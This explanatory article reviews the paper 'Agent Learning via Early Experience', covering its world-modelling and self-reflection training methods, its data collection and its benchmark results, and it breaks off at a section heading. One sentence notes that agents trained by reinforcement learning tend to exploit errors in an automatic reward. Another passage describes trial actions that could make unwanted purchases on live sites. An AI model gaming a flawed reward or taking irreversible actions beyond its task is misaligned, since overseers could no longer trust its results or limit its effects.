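# "Agent Learning via Early Experience": Yu Su and colleagues on training AI agents from their own actions

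## The paper, its authors and the problem it addresses

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by clicking through web pages or calling software tools. Developers have mostly trained such agents to copy recorded examples of a person or a stronger model doing the task. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that agents also try their own actions and learn from what the environment does next, with no score for success or failure. They call the resulting data "early experience". They claim that agents trained this way perform better than agents trained only by copying, cope better with kinds of task the training data did not cover, and are a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a score. The thirty authors worked at Meta and Ohio State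 University. Yu Su, whose research group at Ohio State studies language agents, is one of the two joint last authors.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose an agent has to fill in a visa application on a website. At each step it receives the state, a text version of the page with the field labels, the buttons and whatever the boxes already contain. The agent then chooses an action, such as typing a date into a box or clicking "Next", and the website returns a new page, whose text is the next state. The agent chooses according to its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ picks action $a$ in state $s$. Since the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which writes its next action as text.

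A reward is a number for how well the agent did, and it is hard to assign one for the form. When the agent clicks "Submit", a page appears that reads "Thank you for your application", even if the agent entered the passport's date of issue where the date of expiry belonged. Zhang and colleagues use a similar example, in which a form may seem to go through but the agent doesn't learn whether each entry was right. Someone with the passport could check the entries and work out the reward, but nobody is there to do that during training.

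The paper describes this in the standard notation of a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count, and a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states. The argument depends on $T$ being easier to observe than $R$. On most websites the agent never sees $R$, but it sees a sample from $T$ every time it acts, because some page or error message always comes back.

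### What copying an expert leaves out

Imitation learning needs no reward. It starts from expert demonstrations, which are recordings of states and the actions an expert took in them, and it adjusts the model until those actions become likely. Write $D$ for the collection of recorded pairs, each made up of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took there. Training then looks for the parameters that make this sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

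$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,\,a) \in D} \bigl(-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. The term is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so training pushes hard to raise low probabilities. The sum has many terms even for a modest collection of demonstrations. The authors got 15,464 pairs from 1,571 human demonstrations in WebShop, a simulated online store.

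This is an efficient way to train, and every recorded step gives the model something definite to learn. But the formula doesn't include the next state. The agent learns that the expert clicked "Next" on this page and doesn't learn what the other buttons do. It also doesn't see what happens when it clicks "Next" with a required box empty, because a competent expert would rarely have done that.

When the agent acts on its own, its policy is close to the expert's but not identical, so sooner or later it makes a mistake, such as typing a date in the wrong format, and gets an error page that appears in none of the demonstrations. The agent is more likely to choose badly on a page unlike anything in its training data, and a bad choice leads to a page even less like the ones it was trained on. This is called distribution shift, meaning that the states the agent meets in use come from a different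 distribution than the states in the demonstrations.

An agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time would complete a twenty-step form without a mistake about 36% of the time, if each step is independent. Because of distribution shift, the 95% holds only while the agent stays on pages like those the expert visited. After the first mistake its accuracy falls, and it has had no practice in recovering.

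In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues worked out a remedy in which the agent acts and an expert labels the states it actually reaches. This addresses the cause directly but requires an expert throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues say their own approach does not. They also consider the cheaper option of having stronger models write extra demonstrations. They concede that this widens coverage but expect only incremental gains, because the demonstrations remain fixed and the agent still doesn't see the results of its own choices. They seem right about the cause of the problem, but the gains might not be small, since a large enough set of synthetic demonstrations could include plenty of error pages and recoveries from them.

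### Why the authors did not simply use reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift because the agent trains on the states that its own actions lead to. The authors cite AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of how far the method can go when the rules are fixed and every game ends in a clear win or loss. They argue against using it for language agents because, in their judgement, scalable reinforcement learning for such agents was "not yet mature" in 2025.

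The authors first cite missing rewards, the problem illustrated by the visa form. Long tasks make training harder still. An agent that books a trip may call dozens of tools before anyone can tell whether the booking is any good, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which call was the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and the authors say it made training inefficient and unstable. They add that most realistic environments had no reliable simulator and no standard way to reset, so running the same task thousands of times was expensive and prone to failure. They write that groups that went ahead anyway relied on approximate rewards from larger models, carefully built reward functions or hand-tuned training recipes.

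Su's group had already run into the reward problem while evaluating agents. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had people judge the results. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, although developers had been reporting success rates near 90% on an older benchmark. Most of the newer agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that many environments lack verifiable rewards. To avoid having to keep paying human judges, Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge from language models. It agreed with people about 85% of the time, substantially more often than earlier automatic judges. That is accurate enough to rank agents, but as a reward it would be wrong on about one attempt in seven, and agents trained by reinforcement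 learning tend to exploit errors in the reward.

The difficulty of resetting real websites appears in an earlier paper on which Zhang and Su both worked. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent cannot undo many actions on a site like Amazon, such as placing an order or creating an account. They therefore use a language model as a world model, meaning a model that predicts what an action will do to the environment. Before the agent clicks, the language model describes the page that each candidate action would probably produce, and a second prompt scores these descriptions. In a later revision of the paper, this raised the success rate on 100 live website tasks from 26% to 37%. The gap is only eleven tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but success rates also rose on the paper's two other benchmarks.

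The same paper contains the beginnings of early experience. To get a cheaper world model, Gu and colleagues had a program take random actions on web pages, recorded what changed, and trained a small model on more than three million such records. Nobody had to judge whether the actions were good. "Agent Learning via Early Experience" presents two methods. The first is close to this approach, but it trains the agent's own policy on the results of actions, so the agent doesn't have to consult a separate simulator before every click. The second has the model explain in writing why the expert's action was better than its own alternatives.

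Part of the authors' diagnosis counts against their proposal as well as for it. Early experience has the agent try several actions from the same recorded state, so the environment must be returned to that state before each try. On a live shopping site, that is just as hard for early experience as for reinforcement learning. The approach needs no reward, but it still needs an environment where mistakes do little harm, and the authors ran their experiments in environments of this kind.

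### The "era of experience"

The paper takes its vocabulary from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver, a key developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who devised several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI built on human-made data is approaching a limit, because developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data that could still improve a strong model. They argue that progress will then have to come from data that agents generate by acting. They describe an era of simulation, followed by an era of human data and, next, an era of experience. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* places AlphaGo in the first era and credits the language model GPT-3 with opening the second. Zhang and colleagues present early experience as a bridge between the last two eras, which they represent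 by imitation learning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues differ from Silver and Sutton's essay in what they assume about rewards. Silver and Sutton expect "no shortage of grounded signals", meaning measurements that come from the world rather than from a human rater's opinion, such as heart rate for a fitness assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or sales, costs and error rates. A neural network could combine such signals into a reward that fits the user's goal, and the user's feedback could correct it over time. Zhang and colleagues start from websites that return no usable score.

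Both can be right. The world contains many quantities that an agent could try to raise or lower, but the visa form lacks one the agent could use to check, soon and reliably, whether this particular box is correct. The essay's leading example, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, relied on that kind of feedback. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Such a system checks every step, and few websites offer a comparable check.

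Both works include world models, but their versions differ because of this disagreement. Silver and Sutton want agents to predict the consequences of their actions, including rewards, and to plan with those predictions. Zhang and colleagues have the model predict only the next state, because their setting provides nothing else.

A second difference, which the shared vocabulary tends to hide, is in how the data are generated. The essay describes agents that keep learning through long streams of activity, so that the data improve as the agent does, and it warns that any static procedure for generating data "will quickly become outstripped". In the 2025 work, the agent's initial policy proposes alternative actions at states from expert recordings, and training then uses that collection. By the essay's standard this procedure is fairly static, and it still depends on human data. "Early" is a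 fair word for it, and the authors list continual learning as future work.

### Who did what

The paper lists thirty authors and includes a statement of their contributions. Kai Zhang led the project. He and Su had begun working on ways to scale up training data for web agents before Zhang interned at Meta, where he expanded that work into early experience. Zhang designed both training methods, built the core of the training pipeline, ran the first validations on a household simulator and a set of web tasks, and drafted the manuscript.

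Su conceived the project with Zhang and, as its main scientific adviser, guided its direction, refined its scope and helped shape the text. Yifan Wu, the other joint last author, had an administrative role. She arranged computing power, data and software interfaces within Meta and kept the teams working together. The paper carries Meta's name and used Meta's resources, but its ideas trace back to Su's group in Ohio, and Zhang worked out the detailed design.

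Five other researchers, Xiangchao Chen, Bo Liu, Tianci Xue, Zeyi Liao and Zhihan Liu, each took charge of one test environment, and the statement allows all five to call themselves second author. Xue had also led the study of web agents on live sites. This division of labour matters when reading the results, because the people preparing data for different environments made somewhat different choices about how to sample the agent's alternative actions and how to describe the states that followed.

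### From preprint to conference paper

The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 9 October 2025 and a revised version on 13 October. It later appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul.

The abstract changed in two small places between the 2025 version and the one in the proceedings. The 2025 version opened with the long-term goal of agents that learn from their own experience, "ultimately outperforming humans" in complex real-world tasks. The proceedings version keeps the goal but drops the phrase about humans. The cut is sensible, since none of the experiments was designed to show that agents outperform people.

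The other change strengthens a claim instead. The 2025 abstract said that the results "provide promising signals" that early experience gives a strong foundation for later reinforcement learning. The proceedings version states outright that it does. This claim rests on tests in three of the paper's eight environments, so the earlier, more cautious wording arguably fits the evidence better. The ICML web page for *Agent Learning via Early Experience* still shows the abstract with both original phrases, so readers may find either version under the conference's name.

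## How an agent is trained on the results of its own actions

Zhang and colleagues call their two methods implicit world modeling, in which the model learns to predict the results of actions, and self-reflection, in which it learns from written explanations of the expert's choices. In both, the model first tries alternatives to the expert's actions.

### Collecting the data

The demonstrations contain $N$ states, and in the $i$-th state, $s_i$, the expert takes action $a_i$. Before any training, the model proposes $K$ other actions for that state, $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^K$, where $K$ is called the branching factor. A program carries out each action from $s_i$ and saves the triple $(s_i, a_i^j, s_i^j)$, where $s_i^j$ is the state that followed. Su and colleagues call the resulting $N \times K$ triples rollout data. They usually add the expert's own $N$ steps, since the demonstrations already show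 what came next.

On the visa form, the expert might fill in every box and then click "Next". The agent might click "Next" too early or type a date in the wrong format, and the resulting error page goes into the data. Each trial lasts one step, so the agent doesn't find out whether it can still finish the form after the error.

Starting every trial from $s_i$ takes the most work, because each trial changes the environment. *WebOperator* (2025), a paper on web agents that search through several possible paths, reports that earlier methods reset the environment and then replayed every action up to the state in question. For a twenty-step recording with eight alternatives per state, 160 trials would require 1,520 replayed actions. A simulator that can save and reload its state avoids the replays. Search queries hardly need a reset, because they don't change the search engine.

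Replaying actions is much harder on a live website because the same click or form submission may not have the same effect twice, so the replay can end on a different page. *WebOperator* proposes replaying the actions in a second browser tab and switching to it only if every page matches a saved snapshot. This keeps the agent from continuing on the wrong page, but it can't undo an order the shop has already received. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) treats any action that submits data to a server as irreversible by default, since such actions typically have lasting effects.

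Trial actions could have unwanted consequences outside a simulation. In WebShop, the simulated store, one task is to buy blue wireless headphones for less than \$130. On the product page, the expert selects a shade of blue, but in one trial the agent clicks "Buy Now" instead and completes the purchase. On a real site, the developer would have bought headphones in whatever colour the page had preselected. Other environments offer riskier actions, such as the command that deletes a file. To collect early experience on the visa website, a developer would need a copy of it that sends nothing to a consulate.

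### Predicting the next state

Implicit world modeling trains the model to make the observed next states likely. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{world}}(\theta) = \sum_{(s_i,\,a_i^j,\,s_i^j)\,\in\, D_{\text{rollout}}} \bigl(-\log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)\bigr),$$

where $D_{\text{rollout}}$ is the collection of triples and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the language model gives to a piece of text. The model predicts that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the environment answers "Nothing happens." and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and contributes about 1.02 to the loss.

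The model first trains on the triples for one pass with this loss, and then on the expert's actions with the ordinary imitation loss. The second stage is necessary because the first gives the model practice only in describing pages, and none in choosing actions. Both stages adjust the same parameters $\theta$, which is why the authors call the world model "implicit".

### Explaining the expert's choice

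For self-reflection, a language model receives the current state, the expert's action and its result, and the alternative actions and their results. In most environments, this is the same model that will be trained. It is prompted to use only the information provided to write an internal monologue that analyses the goal, explains why each alternative may be worse, and justifies the expert's action by its expected outcome.

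Write $c_i^j$ for the explanation of why $a_i$ was better than $a_i^j$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{reflection}}(\theta) = \sum_{(s_i,\,a_i^j,\,c_i^j)\,\in\, D_{\text{refl}}} \bigl(-\log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)\bigr).$$

By the product rule for probabilities, each term splits in two:

$$-\log p_\theta(c_i^j \mid s_i) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, c_i^j).$$

Lowering the left-hand part trains the model to write the explanation when given the state. Lowering the right-hand part trains it to take the expert's action after writing the explanation. The alternatives and their results enter this formula only through the explanation. The model that wrote the explanation received them as input, but the model in training receives only $s_i$.

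The formula has one explanation per alternative, but in practice the prompt lists all the alternatives together, and the authors typically ended up with at most one explanation per recorded state. For Tau-Bench, a simulated customer-service desk, they had 5,233 explanations for 5,239 expert actions. They mixed the explanations with the original expert data, so the model also trains on the unaltered demonstrations.

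### Putting two books in a bed

ALFWorld is a household simulator that describes rooms and objects in text. One task is "put two book in bed". At the second step, the agent has walked to a desk and sees three books, a bowl, a mug, two statues and other objects. The expert takes book 3.

For world modeling, the data also include actions that the expert did not take in this state. If the agent examines the desk or a drawer, the simulator returns "Nothing happens." If the agent checks its inventory, the simulator returns "You are not carrying anything." Each of these becomes a training example in which the model predicts the simulator's response from the state and the action. In the second stage, the model learns to output "take book 3 from the desk 1" when given the same state.

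Yu Su and colleagues extracted 21,031 pairs of states and expert actions from 3,553 ALFWorld demonstrations. For each state they tried eight other actions and added the expert's own, which gave $21{,}031 \times 9 = 189{,}279$ triples of state, action and resulting state. The model therefore trained on the results of 168,248 actions that the expert did not choose.

In ALFWorld, self-reflection uses up to three alternatives per state. The model's explanation for the desk is that examining the desk or the drawers turns up nothing new, while taking a book makes direct progress. The explanation also includes a plan to pick up a second book and carry both to the bed. This plan became part of the training text, even though the recorded results reach only one step ahead and so gave the model no evidence that the agent could carry two books at once.

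### How the procedure varied

In the general method, the agent proposes its own alternative actions and learns from what the environment returns. The authors adapted both steps to each environment, as the table shows for world modeling.

| Environment | Expert actions | Alternatives tried at each state | What the model predicts |
|---|---:|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 21,031 | 8, drawn at random from the allowed actions | The simulator's text |
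| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 14,506 | 3, drawn at random from the allowed actions | The simulator's text |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 1,395 | Every valid action | Text on the budget and the plan |
| WebShop (online store) | 15,464 | The model's proposals and up to 5 random actions | A summary of the page |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 7,044 | 5, proposed by the model | A summary of the page |
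| SearchQA (questions needing web-style search) | 7,691 | 30, proposed by the model | A summary of the documents found |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 1,264 | 10, proposed by the model | The result of the tool call |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 5,239 | 5, proposed by the model without the expert's tool | The result of the tool call |

The phrase "the agent's own actions" describes some benchmarks better than others. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the researchers chose the actions for world modeling at random, and the agent would probably never have taken many of them. One ScienceWorld trial, for example, connects a light bulb to a freezer. Random actions can still teach the model how the simulator works, but they are a poor sample of the agent's likely mistakes. TravelPlanner avoids this problem because the researchers tried every valid action in each of 1,395 states. The resulting examples,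 more than 70,000 in total and about fifty per state, necessarily include any valid action the agent would have chosen.

A raw web page can contain hundreds of elements that have nothing to do with the task, and a model that has to predict all of them spends most of its training on irrelevant text. In SearchQA, the authors found that predicting whole documents worked less well than predicting summaries. But a model writes the summaries, and they can be wrong. In a WebArena example, the summary includes a guess that clicking a button "likely opened the filter/search area", and the model in training learns to predict that guess as though the website had returned it.

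### What the training can teach

Learning to predict next states, even perfectly, doesn't teach a model to prefer one action to another. At the desk in ALFWorld, the model could predict the results of taking the book and of examining the drawer, but the loss rewards both predictions equally. The preference comes from the expert data in the second stage. Zhang and colleagues write that next states carry "implicit feedback about action quality", which is true in the sense that a language model has already learned that error messages usually indicate a problem. A model familiar with the environment may plausibly learn more from each demonstration, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

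The authors also expect this broader data to make the agent less vulnerable to distribution shift. The data can help only indirectly, because both methods train the agent to choose actions only in states the expert visited. An agent that has practised on the visa form may foresee that a wrongly formatted date will bring up an error page and avoid typing one. If it reaches the error page anyway, it still has no example of what to do there. The remedy Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011 supplies such examples.

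In self-reflection, the model does compare actions, but on the assumption that the expert was right. Under the prompt, it has to explain why "we decide to take the expert action", with no room to conclude that another action was just as good. With three books on the desk, taking book 1 would presumably work as well as the expert's choice of book 3, but if book 1 came up as an alternative, the model would have to invent a reason against it.

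Some of the human experts in the WebShop recordings made poor shopping choices, so for self-reflection Su and colleagues kept only recordings whose tasks could be finished in fewer than fifteen steps. That left 6,235 examples from 15,464 expert actions. In WebArena, they discarded explanations that supported an action other than the expert's, which left 3,190 examples for 7,044 expert actions. This filter makes the explanations agree with the expert, but it doesn't check that the reasons are true, and it discards any case in which the model correctly spotted a better action.

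### Explanations written in hindsight

A more specific problem is that the model writes its explanations after seeing the results. In a Tau-Bench example, a customer gives her name, Sophia Nguyen, and her zip code. The expert calls a tool that looks up her user ID. The model justifies this call partly by writing that it "has produced a valid user ID outcome, sophia_nguyen_2370". An agent choosing what to do has only the name and the zip code, and can't know the number 2370 until it has made the call.

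The loss still trains the model to write that number from a state that doesn't contain it. The model can memorise this customer's ID, or it can learn to make up plausible IDs for customers it hasn't looked up, which would be a bad habit in a customer-service agent. The damage is limited here because the action after the explanation is the lookup, which returns the real ID.

The BFCLv3 example is more worrying. The user wants to move a file into a new directory called "archive". The explanation given for not creating the directory is that it already exists, but the state describes only the agent's location and the available tools. The information about the directory came from one of the trial actions, which had listed the folder's contents. An agent trained on this explanation learns to skip a check it would need.

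Hindsight can also be useful. In the Tau-Bench example, the alternatives all called a tool with a slightly wrong name, probably because the researchers had removed the correct tool from the list to make the model try something else. The explanation mentions the resulting message that the tool was unknown. That fact will hold for every later customer, whereas the number 2370 belongs to only one. The purpose of early experience is to learn lasting facts about the environment, but the prompt instructs the model to use both kinds of fact without distinguishing them. Some explanations avoid the problem. In a WebArena task to find the best-selling products, the explanation recommends the reports page because such a page "typically contains sales metrics", which an agent could reasonably infer before clicking.

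### What "reward-free" means

Zhang and colleagues describe early experience as "a reward-free bridge" to reinforcement learning on their ICML poster, and write in a summary for general readers that it works with "no score required". Neither training loss contains a reward, but rewards had already been used to help choose the expert recordings in the training data.

In Tau-Bench, the authors selected expert runs by their final reward. In WebArena, they kept the 554 successful runs from a set produced by leading web agents. For SearchQA, they had a model called Search-R1 attempt 7,000 questions five times each and kept at most two correct runs per question. Search-R1's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, so in this environment rewards shaped both the expert's behavior and the selection of its runs.

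Training on successful runs is closely related to reinforcement learning, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows with a short derivation. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $J(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent succeeds, which reinforcement learning tries to raise. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and could have produced any run that the agent produces, then

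$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_E(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\bigl[R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\bigr] + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The inequality follows from $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with the ratio of the two policies as $u$. Failed runs drop out of the right-hand side because their reward is zero. What remains is the log-probability of the successful runs, which imitation learning raises. Imitating filtered runs therefore raises a lower bound on the agent's success rate, although the bound can be loose when the agent behaves very differently from the expert. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes discarding failed runs as a form of "reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning".

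Early experience and imitation learning both start from the same filtered recordings, so the filtering doesn't make the comparison between them unfair. But in these three environments, a person or program had to be able to recognise success before early experience could begin.

The next states that the model learns to predict can also contain judgements of the agent's actions. In TravelPlanner, when the agent books a \$474 flight out of a \$1,700 budget, the next state gives the remaining money and adds "Good start!" When the agent skips the flight, it gives the budget without any praise. In BFCLv3, the target text for more than a dozen unhelpful tools is that they "Cannot help fulfill the user's task", which assesses the action rather than describing a change in the environment. If comments like these consistently follow good and bad actions, predicting them is close to predicting a reward.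 The "Buy Now" page in WebShop displays an actual reward score, although the summary in the paper's example omits its value.

"Reward-free" accurately describes how the trial actions are used. In ALFWorld, the 168,248 results of non-expert actions were used for world modeling without anyone scoring them, whereas reinforcement learning could not have used them without scores. With a safe copy of the visa website and a set of good recordings, a developer could let an agent make thousands of mistakes on the form without grading any of them, though someone would still have to check that the recorded applications were correct.

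## What the authors' experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in eight text environments with three models of about 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). As a baseline, they trained each model by imitation learning alone. The new methods scored higher than the baseline in all 48 comparisons, one for each combination of method, model and environment.

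The table shows results for the 8B model and for the 3B model on WebShop, where the largest gain occurred. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, except in SearchQA, where the authors used F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Model | Imitation | Implicit world modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
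| ALFWorld | Do household chores | 8B | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Run simulated laboratory experiments | 8B | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Plan a trip within a budget and other limits | 8B | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Carry out a series of requests with software tools | 8B | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Serve a shop's customers under its rules | 8B | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
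| SearchQA | Answer questions that take several searches | 8B | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a description | 3B | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| WebShop | The same | 8B | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Complete tasks on copies of websites | 8B | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In most environments, imitation produced most of the improvement. The 8B model completed 25.0% of the ALFWorld tasks before any training and 80.5% after imitation, and early experience added about five points. On WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks from WebArena, the small agents still failed more than 90% of the time after every kind of training. GPT-4-Turbo, an older commercial model given only a prompt, had completed 17.6% of those tasks.

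In the 2025 version of the paper, the authors put the average gain at 9.6 points, and The Decoder's *Meta and Ohio State unveil Early Experience as a new training method* repeated that number. The 48 gains in the authors' table average 5.8 points. Counting only the better method for each model and environment raises the average to 7.2 points. The authors probably averaged only the largest gain in each environment, which gives 9.4 points for the three models in the table.

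### Which method helped where

The authors say that implicit world modeling helps most where the environment responds predictably, as WebShop does, and that self-reflection helps most where the agent has to reason over several steps or satisfy several constraints. Self-reflection scored higher for all three models on TravelPlanner and Tau-Bench, and implicit world modeling scored 7.5 points higher for the 3B model on WebShop. But the Qwen model did better with self-reflection on WebShop, 62.2% against 56.2%, and so did the 3B model in ALFWorld, which is at least as predictable. The pattern has exceptions, so a developer with a new environment would have to try both methods.

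The TravelPlanner gains are the most consistent in the paper, at 12.8 to 15.0 points for self-reflection. They may come partly from the researchers' own knowledge of the task. The explanations for this environment covered budget limits, minimum stays, restaurant variety and the need to return home, which are the kind of requirements a plan must meet to pass. An agent trained on them was therefore reminded of the rules as well as shown the results of its trial actions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the explanations, so the 3B model was partly learning from a larger one.

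### How many of the gains exceed chance

The authors report percentages without error bars and describe no repeated training runs. The task counts and standard errors below are calculated from the paper's scores and test sizes. On TravelPlanner, self-reflection raised the 8B model's successes from 31 to 58 of 180 trips. On WebArena-Lite, implicit world modeling and self-reflection each raised them from 8 to 14 of 165 tasks. On Tau-Bench, the 3B model's successes rose from 28 of 115 customers to 30 with implicit world modeling and 33 with self-reflection.

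If two agents succeed on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Two equally good agents would still differ in score by two standard errors or more about one time in twenty. The gain of 15.0 points on TravelPlanner has a standard error of 4.5, so it is more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. The gain on WebArena-Lite is 3.6 points with a standard error of 2.7, and the gain on Tau-Bench, from two extra customers, is 1.7 points with a standard error of 5.7. Both are under two standard errors, so neither is convincing on its own.

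Some test sizes have to be inferred. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 128, and the BFCLv3 scores match whole numbers out of 75. For WebShop, the authors say they followed the setup of *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), but of two later papers with similar setups, *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses 128 validation tasks and *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses 512. The largest WebShop gain, 18.4 points, is three standard errors even with 128 tasks. Of the 48 gains in the table, five exceed two standard errors if WebShop had 128 tasks and nine do if it had 512, compared with about one expected if there were no real effect.

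This calculation is rough and could be off in either direction. The agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be more precise, but that requires individual results. The formula also ignores chance differences between training runs. Scores vary by chance even when the same agent repeats a test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at a software-engineering benchmark, in which scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Thirty-five of the 48 gains in the early-experience table are smaller than 6 points.

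The evidence for a real effect therefore depends heavily on all 48 gains pointing the same way. The gains are far from independent, because both methods are compared with the same imitation score, so one unlucky imitation run makes two gains look larger. All three models also face the same tasks after training on largely the same demonstrations. A cautious count treats each environment as one coin toss. If early experience made no difference, the chance of it coming out ahead in all eight environments would be only 1 in 256. So early experience, as the authors carried it out, very probably beats their imitation baseline in general, even though most of the individual gains are uncertain.

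Selection could make even that cautious count less reliable. One researcher tried several ways of describing WebShop's pages and kept the most effective one. This is ordinary practice, but it gives the new method more tuning than the baseline. According to the contribution statement, four co-authors also explored additional environments, but the paper gives results only for the eight.

### Kinds of task the training did not cover

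The authors ran out-of-domain tests in three environments. For ALFWorld, they used the benchmark's own out-of-domain tasks. The SearchQA agents had trained on questions from the MuSiQue collection and were tested on questions from three other collections. The BFCLv3 agents had trained on ordinary requests and were tested on ones where the relevant information was surrounded by a lot of irrelevant data, a tool the agent needed was missing, or the user had left out a detail that the agent should have asked for.

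Early experience scored higher in all 18 of these comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points. (The 2025 text gives 9.4, which is the average of the largest gain in each of the three environments.) The largest gain was in ALFWorld, where implicit world modeling raised the 8B model's score from 63.3% to 78.1%. That gain is about 2.6 standard errors if the test had 128 tasks, and nearly three times the same model's gain on familiar tasks. It fits the authors' argument that an agent familiar with the consequences of actions copes better with new situations, but the other two models gained only 3.1 and 6.2 points from the same method.

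Self-reflection beat imitation on average on BFCLv3, but it did worse on some types of task. On tasks with a missing tool, two of the three models scored lower with self-reflection than with imitation (2.7% against 5.3% for Qwen, and zero against 1.3% for the 8B model). The 8B model also scored lower on tasks with a missing detail, at 6.7% against 10.7%. Each drop amounts to between one and three tasks, too few to show that self-reflection does harm. But Zhang and colleagues write that self-reflection is strongest when a change affects which tools are available, which is what the missing-tool tasks test. Self-reflection's lead on BFCLv3 came largely from the tasks with irrelevant data, where the 8B model scored 17.3% against 8.0% with imitation.

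Out-of-domain scores rose in SearchQA, although the authors write that they dropped across all tasks. After imitation, the 8B model scored 41.0 on MuSiQue and 47.4 on the other collections, and the other two models show the same pattern. The other collections are probably easier, since the untrained models also did better on them. The SearchQA results can therefore show whether the gains carry over to other questions, but not whether early experience recovers a loss, because scores didn't drop.

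### Reinforcement learning from each starting point

WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA were the three environments with rewards the authors could use. In these, they continued training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same task. They varied only the starting model, keeping the settings and number of steps the same.

| Environment | Model | Imitation, then GRPO | Implicit world modeling, then GRPO | Self-reflection, then GRPO |
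|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | 3B | 82.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| WebShop | 8B | 80.5 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| ALFWorld | 3B | 92.2 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| ALFWorld | 8B | 93.8 | 97.7 | 98.5 |
| SearchQA, all questions | 7B | 48.6 | 51.1 | 51.4 |

The lead remains after reinforcement learning in every average. On WebShop it is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 2.5 standard errors for the 3B model even if the test had only 128 tasks. The authors cite ALFWorld as a case where the gap grew during reinforcement learning. Measured in points, it grew only for the Qwen model, but all the scores were close to 100 by then, so failure counts give a better idea of the difference. On 128 tasks, the 3B model failed ten times after imitation and GRPO, and once after self-reflection and GRPO.

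Imitation sometimes beat early experience on the MuSiQue questions, which supplied the training tasks for reinforcement learning, although Zhang and colleagues write that the gap "never reverses". The Qwen model scored 47.7 after imitation and GRPO, against 45.9 when it started from implicit world modeling and 46.5 when it started from self-reflection. The 3B model scored 43.6 with imitation and 43.1 with self-reflection. Early experience still has the higher average because of its results on the other collections.

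Starting GRPO from the untrained model usually worked poorly. On WebShop, the 3B model reached 3.9% and the 8B model 0.8%, presumably because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. Qwen was an exception and reached 64.8%, higher than it scored with either early-experience method without rewards. When GRPO followed imitation learning, it raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 41.8% to 82.0%, more than twice the gain from implicit world modeling alone. Early experience is therefore useful preparation where a usable reward exists, but most of the improvement still comes from reinforcement learning.

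### Fewer demonstrations, more alternatives, larger models

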